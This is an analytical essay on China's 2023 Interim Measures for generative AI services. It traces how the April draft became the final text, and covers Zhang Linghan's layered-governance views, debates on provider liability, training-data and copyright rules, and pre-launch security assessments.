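# Zhang Linghan on Regulating Generative AI and China's 2023 Interim Measures

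## Zhang Linghan and the change from the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in China on 15 August 2023. They govern services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public. Most of their duties fall on the "provider", the person or organisation that uses generative AI to offer such a service, whether through an app or a programming interface. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call the Measures China's first binding regulation on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had released a stricter draft for public comment on 11 April 2023, and commentators disagree about what the softening meant. Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor who takes part in government consultations on technology law, is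 well placed to explain the change, though her traceable comment on the Measures is short and dates from 2026.

Zhang teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, where she directs the Institute for AI Law and Governance. CERRE's *Zhang Linghan*, a biographical page from the Brussels think tank, credits her with years of advisory work on Chinese legislation about algorithms, platforms, data security and AI. TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024) says she belongs to expert committees at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, and to the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Both ministries co-signed the Interim Measures, but neither CERRE nor TIME connects her with any particular clause. She is also the first-listed author of a proposed AI law that a group of Chinese scholars published in March 2024. The newsletter that carried an English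 version of Zhang's *Leading international practices in labeling AI-generated content* says she led the work on the proposal. The proposal has no official standing, and its English translation, CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), is subtitled "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars".

### The earlier rules

The Interim Measures build on two older sets of rules. One is the provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what appears in a news feed or a video app, which the CAC and three other departments issued at the end of 2021. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces them to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms decide what users read. The provisions created "algorithm filing", which requires developers of services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity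 for social mobilisation to register how they train and deploy their algorithms and to complete a security self-assessment. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of such services to use the same registry.

The other set deals with "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. According to Sheehan, Tencent popularised the term as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes". The Cyberspace Administration of China's deep synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), are dated 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023. They require labels on synthetic content that might mislead people, and Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers providers to them for labelling. In her article on labelling, Zhang likewise treats the Interim Measures as continuing that duty.

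OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC finalised the deep synthesis rules. Those rules already covered most generative AI on paper, and Sheehan found that the April draft covered almost exactly the same ground, with more emphasis on text and training data. The research firm China Policy reported in *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* that Wang Ran of Tianjin University Law School doubted the need for any new rules because the overlap was so large.

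### From April to August 2023

The CAC took comments on its draft until 10 May 2023. The order at the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Chinese text of the Interim Measures, records that a CAC meeting approved the Measures on 23 May and that the heads of seven departments signed them on 10 July. The Measures were published on 13 July. The CAC's approval came thirteen days after the consultation closed, and the joint order came about seven weeks after that. It is unclear whether the main changes were made before or after the CAC's approval.

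*Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, attributes the substantial revision to public feedback. Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and research institutes close to the ministries among those who gave feedback. Legal scholars had complained too. Wang Bin of Nankai University, whom China Policy cites, argued that rules imposed too early keep an industry from maturing. But Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of China's Great Firewall, worried that chatbots could threaten the state by manipulating their users.

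Statements by political leaders may also have influenced the changes. An official question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, opens its account of the Measures with Xi Jinping's instruction to a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. On the day the Measures were published, Jia and Wang (2023) noted in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that Premier Li Qiang had publicly supported big technology companies the day before. None of this shows which pressure led to the changes, and Sun and Zeng say only that several "appear attributable" to the feedback.

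### What changed

The clearest change is in Article 2, which sets the scope. In DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the April draft applies to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and also to services for the public. The final text exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The Measures therefore don't cover a bank that runs a model only for its own staff or a laboratory that trains a model without releasing it.

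How much this conceded depends on how one reads the draft. The Chinese sentence is looser than the translation and can also mean that the rules covered people who develop or use generative AI *in order to* serve the public. On that reading, the draft never covered laboratories, and the July text only made this explicit. Sun and Zeng treat the new wording as only partly resolving an ambiguity, since the Measures still do not define "the public". They add that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis have no comparable limit, so a service sold only to businesses might fall outside the Measures but still have to comply with those rules.

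The final text also offers industry more than the draft did. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight, and to supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" and varies by category and grade of service. Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, shared computing power, public platforms for training data and the orderly opening of government data. Sun and Zeng call these three articles pro-business additions, but the draft already had an article supporting home-grown innovation and international cooperation in basic AI technology, as Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a markup comparing the two texts, shows. The July version expanded this support considerably, but set no budget or deadline and gave companies no enforceable entitlement.

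The CAC issued the April draft alone. Six other agencies joined it in issuing the final text: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. Sun and Zeng infer that the CAC's role became less prominent and that promoting the industry passed to bodies such as the science ministry. That seems right but incomplete, because the CAC kept important powers. Article 20, which had no counterpart in the April draft, has the CAC call on other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules.

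The April draft allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars) for serious violations, or for refusal to correct them, where no existing law set a punishment. It also allowed regulators to end a service. Article 21 of the Measures removes both penalties and goes no further than suspension. Providers can still face criminal liability and fines under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. The draft's fine would have been trivial for a company the size of Baidu, so removing it probably mattered more as a gesture than as a saving.

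The drafters also softened the wording on accurate output and training data, limited the security assessment to public-opinion services, and added "interim" to the title. The Measures have no expiry date, so the word by itself does not legally limit how long they last.

### Zhang's explanation

In *Progressive AI regulation*, an opinion article for China Daily's global edition, Zhang (2026) describes Chinese AI rules as a series of quick responses to particular problems. Recommendation algorithms raised fears about information bubbles and manipulation, and deep synthesis raised fears about fabricated images and stolen identities. She argues that generative AI was harder to regulate because one system can write, draw and code in almost any setting, so its risks can appear anywhere.

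In her account, the Measures addressed this difficulty with a "layered and adaptive framework". Layered governance means setting different duties for the underlying models and for the services built on them. Regulators focused on services, above all on the security of information content, and left room for models to develop. She reads the word "interim" as a sign that the rules are open to change, with room for a fuller AI law once the technology matures. She judges the Measures favourably, saying they balance "continuity and innovation", and names no defect in them.

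That is a defence of the finished design. Zhang does not mention the April draft, the deleted fines or the added departments in the article. Her account fits the exemption in Article 2, which covers work on models until someone offers the result to the public. It fits less well with other provisions, because providers also have duties concerning the data and labelling behind their models, and inspectors may ask how their algorithms work. Given those provisions, she could not claim much more than that the Measures "primarily" regulate the service layer.

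Searches found no interviews, comments or papers from 2023 in which Zhang compares the draft with the final text, so it is unclear whether her view changed between April and July. The closest evidence is a later paper on a different question, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"). In it, Zhang (2024) argued that a future statute should aim to promote development, put people at the centre, and set out general provisions that legislators could fill in by stages. The aim of promoting development is closer to Article 3 of the July text than to anything in the April draft, but inferring her views in spring 2023 from it would be guesswork.

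Her 2026 article also claims more broadly that Chinese regulation is "problem-driven" and responds to observable rather than hypothetical risks. The official question-and-answer text supports her to a degree, since it lists false information, privacy violations, data security and bias as problems that generative AI had already caused. But Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of the balance between regulation and innovation, describes the April draft as pre-emptive and heavy on control, and the July text as a sharp turn away from it. If Kawashima is right, Zhang's description fits the final text better than the draft. Zhang also calls the Chinese approach iterative, with each measure building on the last. The softening fits that description, but a tightening would have fitted it equally well, so the term is of limited use in explaining the change.

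### A less favourable reading

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, saw the same leniency but drew a different lesson from it. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (October 2023), she argued that the government was trying to bolster the industry, contrary to the popular view that firms were struggling under state control. She developed the argument in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. It rests on what the American scholar Richard McAdams called the expressive power of law, meaning that a law can change behaviour by informing people and helping them coordinate, apart from any punishment. In her view, the Interim Measures signal to companies, investors and officials that Beijing wants AI to grow, while offering "little protective value to the Chinese public".

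She gives reasons why Beijing would want this. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has a stake in their success. American limits on chip exports intensified the rivalry with the United States, and a weak economy in 2023 made officials keen to restore business confidence after their 2020–2022 crackdown on technology firms. Harms such as job losses and discrimination did not yet threaten political stability.

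The general changes between the two texts support her point about signalling. Clauses that "encourage" and "support" without money or deadlines do little more than announce a policy, and the same is true of deleting a small fine. Her judgement on protection is harder to accept in full. Article 11 bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and obliges them to handle requests to see, correct or delete it, and Article 15 requires a working complaints channel. But the drafters removed the April draft's ban on profiling users from what they type, a loss that Sun and Zeng also point out. The public gained some protection on paper, but how much it gained in practice depends on enforcement, which can't be judged from the wording.

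Angela Huyue Zhang also acknowledges that the regime has a strict side. She describes the pre-launch security assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed, and she traces China's early action on AI to fear of losing control over public discourse. One set of rules can be both lenient towards industry and strict about speech. Zhang Linghan describes much the same priority in friendlier terms, saying that the Measures focus on "information content security".

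The two scholars disagree less about the text than about the risks of waiting. Zhang Linghan thinks a light first step lets regulators learn and add rules as risks appear. Angela Huyue Zhang fears that those rules will come too late, and that the lag could lead to accidents or even disasters. Regulators have kept adding rules. Zhang Linghan cites the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content and the 2026 measures on anthropomorphic services, such as virtual companions. Both deal with content and how people use AI services, so they do little to address worries about what the models themselves might do.

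### The Measures in 2026

The Interim Measures took effect more than three years ago, and no repeal or replacement had come to light by early December 2026. Zhang's April 2026 article treats them as part of the existing framework. Because they were issued by government departments, they rank below statutes and State Council regulations, so a national AI law could override them.

The State Council, China's cabinet, signalled that AI law in its legislative plan of June 2023, before the Measures came out, and its 2024 plan again listed a draft as a preparatory project for submission to the national legislature (Geopolitechs, 2024). In May 2026 it said that it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to Phoebe Zhang's South China Morning Post report, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (2026). The report describes courts facing a surge of AI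 cases without a unified framework. In one case, far removed from the content rules of 2023, a Hangzhou court ruled against a company that had dismissed a worker after telling him AI could replace him.

In April 2026, Zhang Linghan described a continuing transition towards a "higher-level AI legal framework" but did not say when it would be complete. In October 2026, four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published their own expert draft of an AI law. Interviewees in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft tries to protect users while addressing companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

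## Who is responsible for what a model generates

Before chatbots, Chinese internet law mostly divided responsibility for online content between the people who made it and the platforms that hosted it. Rules from 2020 define a content producer as a person or organisation that makes, copies or publishes online content, as Xiong Qi (2025) notes in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, an article on the copyright liability of generative AI platforms. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) explains that under those rules, producers may not publish illegal material and must guard against undesirable material, such as vulgarity or regional prejudice. Platforms must manage what others publish by registering users, reviewing posts and comments, and dealing with rumours.

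A chatbot fits neither description well. Its users supply only the question, so the company does more than host content, but nobody at the company writes the answer or reads it before the user does. The legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) reported a lawsuit over one such answer. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's own admissions information, the chatbot said it had made a mistake and recommended suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot declare an intention, and that the offer was not the company's declaration either.

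Responsibility for the false information is a separate matter from the promise. Zhong Lun regards ChatGPT as both a producer and a platform, with the duties of both. The Interim Measures treat the provider as the producer and add some duties similar to a platform's.

### The duties in the draft and the final text

Article 5 of the April draft made providers, in DigiChina's translation, "bear responsibility as the producer of the content generated by the product". Article 9 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's final text makes them responsible, in accordance with law, as "producers of online information content", a term from the 2020 rules on illegal and undesirable content. The draft's looser phrase could have supported an argument that providers owe compensation for any harm their output causes. The final phrase makes that argument harder but doesn't rule it out. Little changed for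 the regulator, since the provider is still responsible for the output as though it had written it.

The drafters also moved the reference to programming interfaces from Article 5 of the draft to the definition of a provider in Article 22 of the final version. Under the draft, a company whose interface let others generate text was plainly a producer of that text. The change makes it easier to argue that a company selling access only to other businesses falls outside the Measures.

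The final Measures relaxed the accuracy requirement more. Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model can guarantee, and banned "false information" outright. The final Article 4 calls for effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. It bans "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息) as one kind of content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations. A wrong date in a history answer is therefore probably no longer a violation in itself.

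The drafters did not soften the political bans in the same way. Both versions prohibit subversion, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred and obscene content. The drafters deleted a vague clause about content that might upset economic or social order, but they added bans on threatening social stability and on harming national security, national interests or the country's image. They also extended the article, which had covered only companies that provide a service, to people who use one.

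Under Article 15 of the draft, a provider that found non-compliant content, or heard of it from a user, had to filter it and then prevent the model from generating it again, by retraining or similar means, within three months. Article 14 of the final text has no deadline and covers only illegal content, whereas the draft covered every breach of the rules. Retraining remains among the remedies, but providers no longer have to ensure that the output never recurs, which would be about as hard to promise as perfect accuracy. The final text also adds two reporting duties. Providers must report illegal content to the authorities, as well as promptly stopping and removing it, and they must report users who break the law and keep records of what those users did.

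### Zhang's three layers

The Measures place nearly all these duties on one kind of company, the provider. Zhang (2023) proposed a different arrangement in *生成式人工智能的法律定位与分层治理* ("The Legal Positioning and Hierarchical Governance of Generative AI"), published in *Modern Law Science* the same month as the Measures. In her abstract, she criticises the existing law on two grounds but mentions neither the April draft nor the final text.

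Zhang criticises the older regulatory framework for sorting companies into technical supporters, service providers and content producers, while the industry is divided into foundation models, specialised models and service applications. A company that supplies a foundation model to others looks like a technical supporter, yet its model composes the words that users read, and the same company may run its own chatbot. Zhang also argues that the older regulatory tools are hard to apply because of the way generated content spreads and the technical indicators involved. For example, a platform can take down a post that everybody sees, but a chatbot's answer may appear only once, in a private conversation.

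Zhang proposes regulating the model itself and setting different rules for each layer. She regards foundation models as a new digital infrastructure because every industry can build on them and they supply both content for people and synthetic data for machines, so she wants the law to promote their development. She recommends prudence and tolerance for specialised models, which companies adapt to a field such as medicine. Regulators would sort these models by type and grade and give them a "reasonable safe harbour", which protects a company from liability as long as it meets certain conditions, as when a video site removes pirated films after a complaint. For services, she wants "agile governance", with rules that regulators can adjust quickly, and a reasonable system for tolerating errors.

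The English abstract calls this last idea "fault tolerance". Fault tolerance, or error tolerance (容错), usually means not punishing people for honest mistakes in Chinese policy. It is easy to confuse with fault liability, which concerns whether an injured person can recover money from a careless company. The abstract does not specify which errors regulators should forgive or what a company must do to enter the safe harbour.

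The closest Zhang comes to proposing a fault rule is Article 85 of the scholars' draft AI law of 2024, which Xu Wei (2025) summarises in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, a study of damages for harm by generative AI. The draft presumes the company was at fault if the AI is "critical", unless the company proves it was not careless, while for other AI the ordinary rule applies and the injured person has to prove fault. Because a group wrote the draft, Article 85 may not match Zhang's own preference.

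Zhang later described the Measures as "layered", which is generous by the standard of her 2023 paper. The Measures exempt models not offered to the public, and Article 16 provides for future rules by category and grade, but they have no separate class for specialised models and no safe harbour.

### A false medical answer

Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on another firm's foundation model, and the chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together.

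Under the Interim Measures, the chatbot company is the provider because it offers the service to the public. Article 9 gives it a producer's responsibility for the answer, and Article 4 requires it to take effective measures for accuracy, presumably stricter ones than a poetry app would need. If the answer counts as illegal content, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, correct the model and report the matter. The company can add its own filters, but it may be unable to correct the model if only the supplier can retrain it. The supplier would share the responsibility if selling access to the chatbot company counts as serving the public, but the Measures do not specify whether it does. They also contain no rule on compensation, so the patient would have to sue under general civil law.

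Under Zhang's scheme, each company's obligations would depend on what it did. The supplier would come under rules meant to promote foundation models. If the chatbot company had trained the model further on medical texts, it would also count as the maker of a specialised model. It would probably face a demanding grade because the subject is medicine, and it could claim the safe harbour if it had met the conditions. As operator of the app, it would have to respond quickly, but regulators might excuse an isolated error.

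This matches duties to control better than the Measures do, since a company that merely runs an app can do little about how somebody else trained the model. But the patient could fare worse, because each layer gets some leniency, and if every company can rely on its own, nobody may have to pay. If a medical chatbot counted as critical AI, a presumption of fault would help, because the company rather than the patient would have to explain what went wrong. Liu Xuerong (2024), in *从失范到规范*, applies the same three layers more strictly and wants regulators to trace responsibility back through them, so that companies cannot escape it by claiming that technology is neutral.

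### The Guangzhou judgment

In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a suit by the company Xinchuanghua against the operator of a generative AI service that produced images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. According to Xiong, the court found that the operator had no complaints channel, warning about potential risks or conspicuous labels, and had not taken technical steps to avoid images substantially similar to the originals. The court called for further measures, such as keyword filtering, to keep the service from generating more such images. Xu reports that the court awarded 10,000 yuan, including the claimant's reasonable expenses.

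The Interim Measures require the complaints channel and the labels, so a breach of administrative rules helped to establish liability towards a private company. Xiong objects to that reasoning. In his view, the Measures call providers "producers" to protect national security and the public interest, and courts should not apply the term in copyright law. He reads the judgment as treating the operator as the supplier of the images and therefore as a direct infringer. The Hangzhou Internet Court reasoned differently in a similar case and was upheld on appeal. It held that a platform has no automatic duty to review prompts in advance and is liable for assisting an infringement only if it was itself at fault. By Xiong's account, both courts still found that the platforms had done too little.

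Xu defends low awards because a chatbot usually shows infringing content to one user at a time, and the provider is normally careless at worst, unless it ignores a complaint. He suspects that 10,000 yuan was slightly punitive if the service had generated only a few Ultraman images. But a provider may also do a little harm to very many people, few of whom will sue, so he thinks damages alone will not deter it and regulators have to impose penalties too. By that reasoning the Measures are weak, because their own penalties go no further than suspension.

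### Zhang's case for labels

Labels, one of the things missing in Guangzhou, are central to Zhang's thinking about content. In *人工智能生成内容标识制度的逻辑更新与制度优化*, a paper on reforming the labelling system, Zhang and Jia Siyao (2024) argued that the methods for sorting users' posts no longer work when the quality of generated content varies so much. They wanted labels to become the core of content governance and to show readers where content came from and whether it is likely to be true. In their view, developers and providers should disclose the quality of the information and correct falsehoods on their own initiative, because they know more about their systems than users do. The paper proposes a mandatory "quality spectrum" label showing the source, the responsible party and the quality of the content.

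The Labelling Measures of 2025 do less than that. In her article on them, Zhang explains that explicit labels show which content a machine generated, while implicit labels in a file's metadata show who generated it and who spread it. She follows the duties through three stages:

- When a service generates text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, its provider adds both kinds of label.
- When content circulates, platforms check the metadata and add prominent notices, and app stores check labelling materials when they review an app.
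- When users upload generated content, they declare it as such.

Zhang says that labels curb false information, help users understand a product and let regulators trace content. One of her examples is a fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024, in which criminals faked a video conference with a company's executives and stole up to HK$200 million. Visible labels would do little to stop such criminals, who have good reason to remove them. Metadata and platform checks might do more, but only if the file passes through a platform that checks it. The English translation of the article mistakenly dates the Interim Measures to 2022 and credits them with the world's first departmental rule on labelling generated content. Both details fit the deep synthesis rules instead.

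For the patient in the medical example, an ordinary label adds almost nothing, because anyone using a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote the answer. A quality label would be more useful, and Zhang still expects the system to move from checking whether content is machine-made to judging whether it has "sufficient reliability". This would be difficult because a provider would have to grade answers it cannot foresee. Labels may also help the company more than the patient. Xu argues that AI labels and warnings about accuracy reduce the harm that false statements do to a person's reputation, since readers have less reason to believe the statements. He still wants courts to presume harm, because people increasingly trust what chatbots produce.

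### Ordinary service provider, dual role or fault

Xiong would treat providers as ordinary network service providers, with the same kind of safe harbour as a search engine or a hosting site. He argues that the platform neither supplies the infringing work nor stores it in advance, that it cannot determine what a given prompt will produce, and that the user, not the platform, publishes the result. A platform that steers users towards infringing prompts would lose the protection. Once a particular prompt reliably reproduces someone's work, the platform might have to alter the model. He opposes a new legal category for now, because lawmakers would have to write a full set of liability rules and exemptions while the technology is still changing quickly. That is a practical objection to schemes like Zhang's, although she would presumably reply that the old categories already fail.

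His comparison with search works fairly well in copyright, where a user who types "Ultraman" has chosen the character. It works badly for the medical chatbot, because the patient did not ask for a falsehood, and a search engine at least leads to a page whose author the patient could sue.

Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, treats the provider as both content producer and platform manager, and therefore as having a duty to review. A provider that neglects this duty would normally bear only supplementary liability, paying a share of what the main wrongdoer does not cover. If it knew or should have known of the infringement, it would be jointly liable and might owe punitive damages. This approach suits cases where a user misuses a model, but the false medical answer may involve no other wrongdoer whose liability the provider could supplement. An article in Xihua University's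 journal, *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, avoids that problem by defining a "new type of network service provider", liable for its own fault and obliged both to prevent harm and to respond to complaints.

Scholars have also disagreed about whether liability should require fault. Xu has argued that it should not, and lists the civil law scholar Wang Liming among those who think it should. The Supreme People's Court adopted Wang's position in its AI guidelines of September 2026, according to Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Shen says there is no liability without fault, and he defends the rule as a way to keep legal risk from discouraging innovation. The guidelines also require a person's authorisation for a digital avatar and confirm that courts can order a company to stop an ongoing or imminent violation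 of personality rights, such as the rights to one's name, face and voice. No comment by Zhang on these guidelines or on the Guangzhou judgment has been found.

If Shen's description is right, a provider's responsibility as a content producer does not by itself require it to compensate anyone. The medical chatbot company could have to correct and report its false answer and still owe the patient nothing. The patient would win only if the company had failed to do something it should have done, such as warn users or act on earlier complaints. The Interim Measures can still matter here because, as Xu observes, fault mostly consists of breaking protective rules like theirs. Shen does not say who has to prove fault, which may decide the case if the patient cannot examine the model.

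## Training data and the security assessment before launch

Patients who cannot examine a model depend on checks made before its public release. Article 7 of the Interim Measures governs providers' training data. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for some services.

### From guaranteed truth to "effective measures"

Article 7 of the April draft required providers to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", in DigiChina's translation. The final Article 7 keeps all four qualities but requires only effective measures to improve them. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes this as a move from prescribed outcomes to a process-based standard. Read literally, the draft put a provider in breach if its data contained false pages, however carefully it had filtered them, whereas compliance with the final text depends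 on the filtering.

Developers could not have met the draft's duty with text gathered from the web, because there is far too much of it for people to check and it includes novels, advertisements, jokes and mistaken arguments. The four qualities also conflict, since a diverse collection of opinions will contain many that are not objective. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, thought the rule might push Chinese teams to build better filters, but she expected that it would mainly make it hard for them to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors.

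Providers must still use data from lawful sources. The final text extends this requirement to foundation models, which matters to companies that build on someone else's model. Providers also need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information.

Providers also may not infringe intellectual property rights. The draft prohibited training data that contained infringing content, so including an unlicensed copy of a novel could break the rule. The final text instead prohibits providers from infringing other people's rights. Copyright law determines whether training on the novel does that, although using a pirated copy may still violate the requirement that data come from a lawful source.

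### Zhang on Chinese-language data and copyright

Searches found no comment by Zhang Linghan on the wording of Article 7, but she has discussed training data more generally. At a seminar she chaired in Beijing in January 2024, she argued that Chinese developers were still catching up with American companies because they struggled to get high-quality data, and that only about 4 per cent of a typical training corpus was in Chinese. She thought further restrictions would make this harder, but she also wanted policymakers to consider how to pay the people whose work is used to train models.

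Her figure is plausible. Wang and Zhi (2024), of a Chinese institute for research on the information industry, put Chinese at 4.8 per cent of Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, and at 1.3 per cent of the text on the world's websites. A small share of a huge archive can still be a lot of text, so the percentages alone don't prove a shortage. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology offers better evidence in the 2024 collection *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"). She reports that Chinese models train mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and that intellectual property rules make commercial data and the academic database CNKI largely unavailable.

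In her essay for that collection, Zhang calls for the law to increase the supply of high-quality data and to set up mechanisms for coordinating and sharing it across the AI industry. The scholars' draft AI law that she led also contains a fair-use provision for training, which would let developers who met its conditions use copyrighted works without permission. Cheng proposes a similar rule and specifies that the use must transform the original work and must not interfere with its normal use or unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The developer would pay nothing but would have to respect the author's right to be named.

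Zhang wants creators to be paid, which is in tension with fair use, since fair use normally requires no payment. A levy on developers might reconcile the two, but she does not propose one in the essay.

Chinese law has not adopted her provision. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*, warn that training on copyrighted works carries a real risk of infringement because China has no clear general exception for text and data mining. Another part of the same guide (Chambers, 2026) is more favourable, stating that training "may constitute fair use" and that platforms have no general obligation to review training data in advance. Hu Kaizhong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, however, argued in July 2026 that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright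 debate* (2026).

The copyright regulator has since made rules on training data a priority in its new five-year plan, as MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (2026) reported in September. Until those rules exist, Article 7 requires providers to respect copyright limits that lawyers still interpret differently.

### Zhang Xinbao on personal information

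Zhang Xinbao, a law professor at Renmin University, deals with the other main restriction on data. In *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* (2024), a paper on personal information in training data, he proposes reading the Personal Information Protection Law more loosely at the training stage, or making exceptions to it. He distinguishes two cases:

- **Information already public.** Developers could train on it under a generous reading of the purpose for which it was disclosed.
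- **Information not yet public.** Developers would still need consent, but he would relax the rule that ties data to its original purpose and adjust the rules on notice and consent.

People would keep their rights over their data, such as the right to have it deleted. Zhang concedes that technical realities limit those rights, presumably because a company cannot easily remove one person's details from a trained model. Regulators would do most of the protecting. A company sued for damages could cite its compliance with regulatory requirements to show that it was not at fault. That would be a powerful defence under the fault rule that the Supreme People's Court adopted in 2026.

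His proposal could work without any change to Article 7, which accepts consent *or* another legal ground. The technical standard discussed below also accepts either. Its English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), mistakenly joins the two with "and", which would make consent necessary in every case.

Like Zhang Xinbao, Zhang Linghan wants to supply developers with data, but nothing she has written on the AI law supports loosening privacy rules in this way. In her essay she insists that innovation must not come at the expense of individual rights. The compliance exemption she wants would apply to administrative and criminal liability, whereas Zhang Xinbao's defence would work against the injured person's claim for damages.

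### Who must undergo the assessment

Article 6 of the draft would have required anyone about to offer generative AI to the public to submit a security assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) under rules from 2018 and complete an algorithm filing. Article 17 of the CAC's final text imposes both duties only on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

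None of the AI rules defines that phrase. In an early guide to the procedure, Xie and Zhao (2023) of the law firm Han Kun rely on the 2018 rules, which list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people to act. They advise reading the phrase broadly. In their experience, a service may qualify if it is open to unspecified users or has a comment function. A public chatbot will therefore usually need an assessment. A company that sells only to other businesses may need one too if its customers use the product to serve the public.

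The draft required a security assessment for every service offered to the public, while the final version requires one for only some of them. Slaughter and May call the final requirement "a tightening" of the draft's, but the texts don't support this on the question of who must be assessed. One could argue that the draft's scope was no wider than the final version's, because it referred to the 2018 rules, which apply only to public-opinion services. In that case the scope stayed the same. Duan and colleagues read the final text as a whole as more tolerant of an immature technology.

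The claim is better supported by what the assessment may contain, because the assessment can be more demanding even though fewer services may need one. The draft named the 2018 rules, while the final article refers to "relevant national provisions", which Xie and Zhao took to mean that the assessment could go beyond those rules. The standards issued since then are detailed.

### What a provider submits and who reviews it

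Algorithm filing is the simpler procedure. According to Xie and Zhao, the company registers in the CAC's online system and then enters details of the algorithm and the product. The most important documents are a statement of how the company manages algorithm security and a self-assessment report. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, the company has ten working days after launch to file, and the regulator has thirty working days to decide. But in 2023 filing took two to three months, because companies often had to correct their documents. Firms that only supply the technology for deep synthesis must also file, and Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) still list this duty in Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI rules.

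The security assessment examines the company and its service more closely. It covers staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and the review of content. Three authorities may be involved:

- The CAC runs the assessment that most AI companies have in mind.
- The police receive reports under the 2018 rules, through their own online platform.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a separate system for new telecommunications and internet services.

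Xie and Zhao found in August 2023 that companies easily confused these assessments and that it was unclear whether the authorities would merge them.

Article 17 does not specify what happens to a service that fails the assessment. It also omits the draft's statement that the assessment must come before the service opens, so the timing depends on other rules and on practice. Regulators can go as far as suspending a service, but distributors can act sooner. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected to ChatGPT because they lacked the permits needed in China.

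### The thresholds in the national standards

The Measures set no numerical thresholds for judging a dataset or a model, leaving those to technical standards. The two national standards used here have been in force since 1 November 2025. The main one, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), or GB/T 45654, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and is meant to support filing and testing. According to CSET, its drafters based it on a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but a provider that ignored it would have trouble showing regulators that its own measures were effective. Zhang Linghan is among the main drafters, and her university is among the drafting organisations, alongside Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The list has more than 80 names, so no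 particular threshold can be credited to her.

In the first test, the provider samples each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it, and samples the collected data afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of a sample contains illegal or undesirable information, the provider must exclude the whole source. Suppose a company checks 2,000 pages from a web forum. If 90 fail (4.5 per cent), it may collect from the forum but must still filter everything before training. If 120 fail (6 per cent), it must exclude the whole forum.

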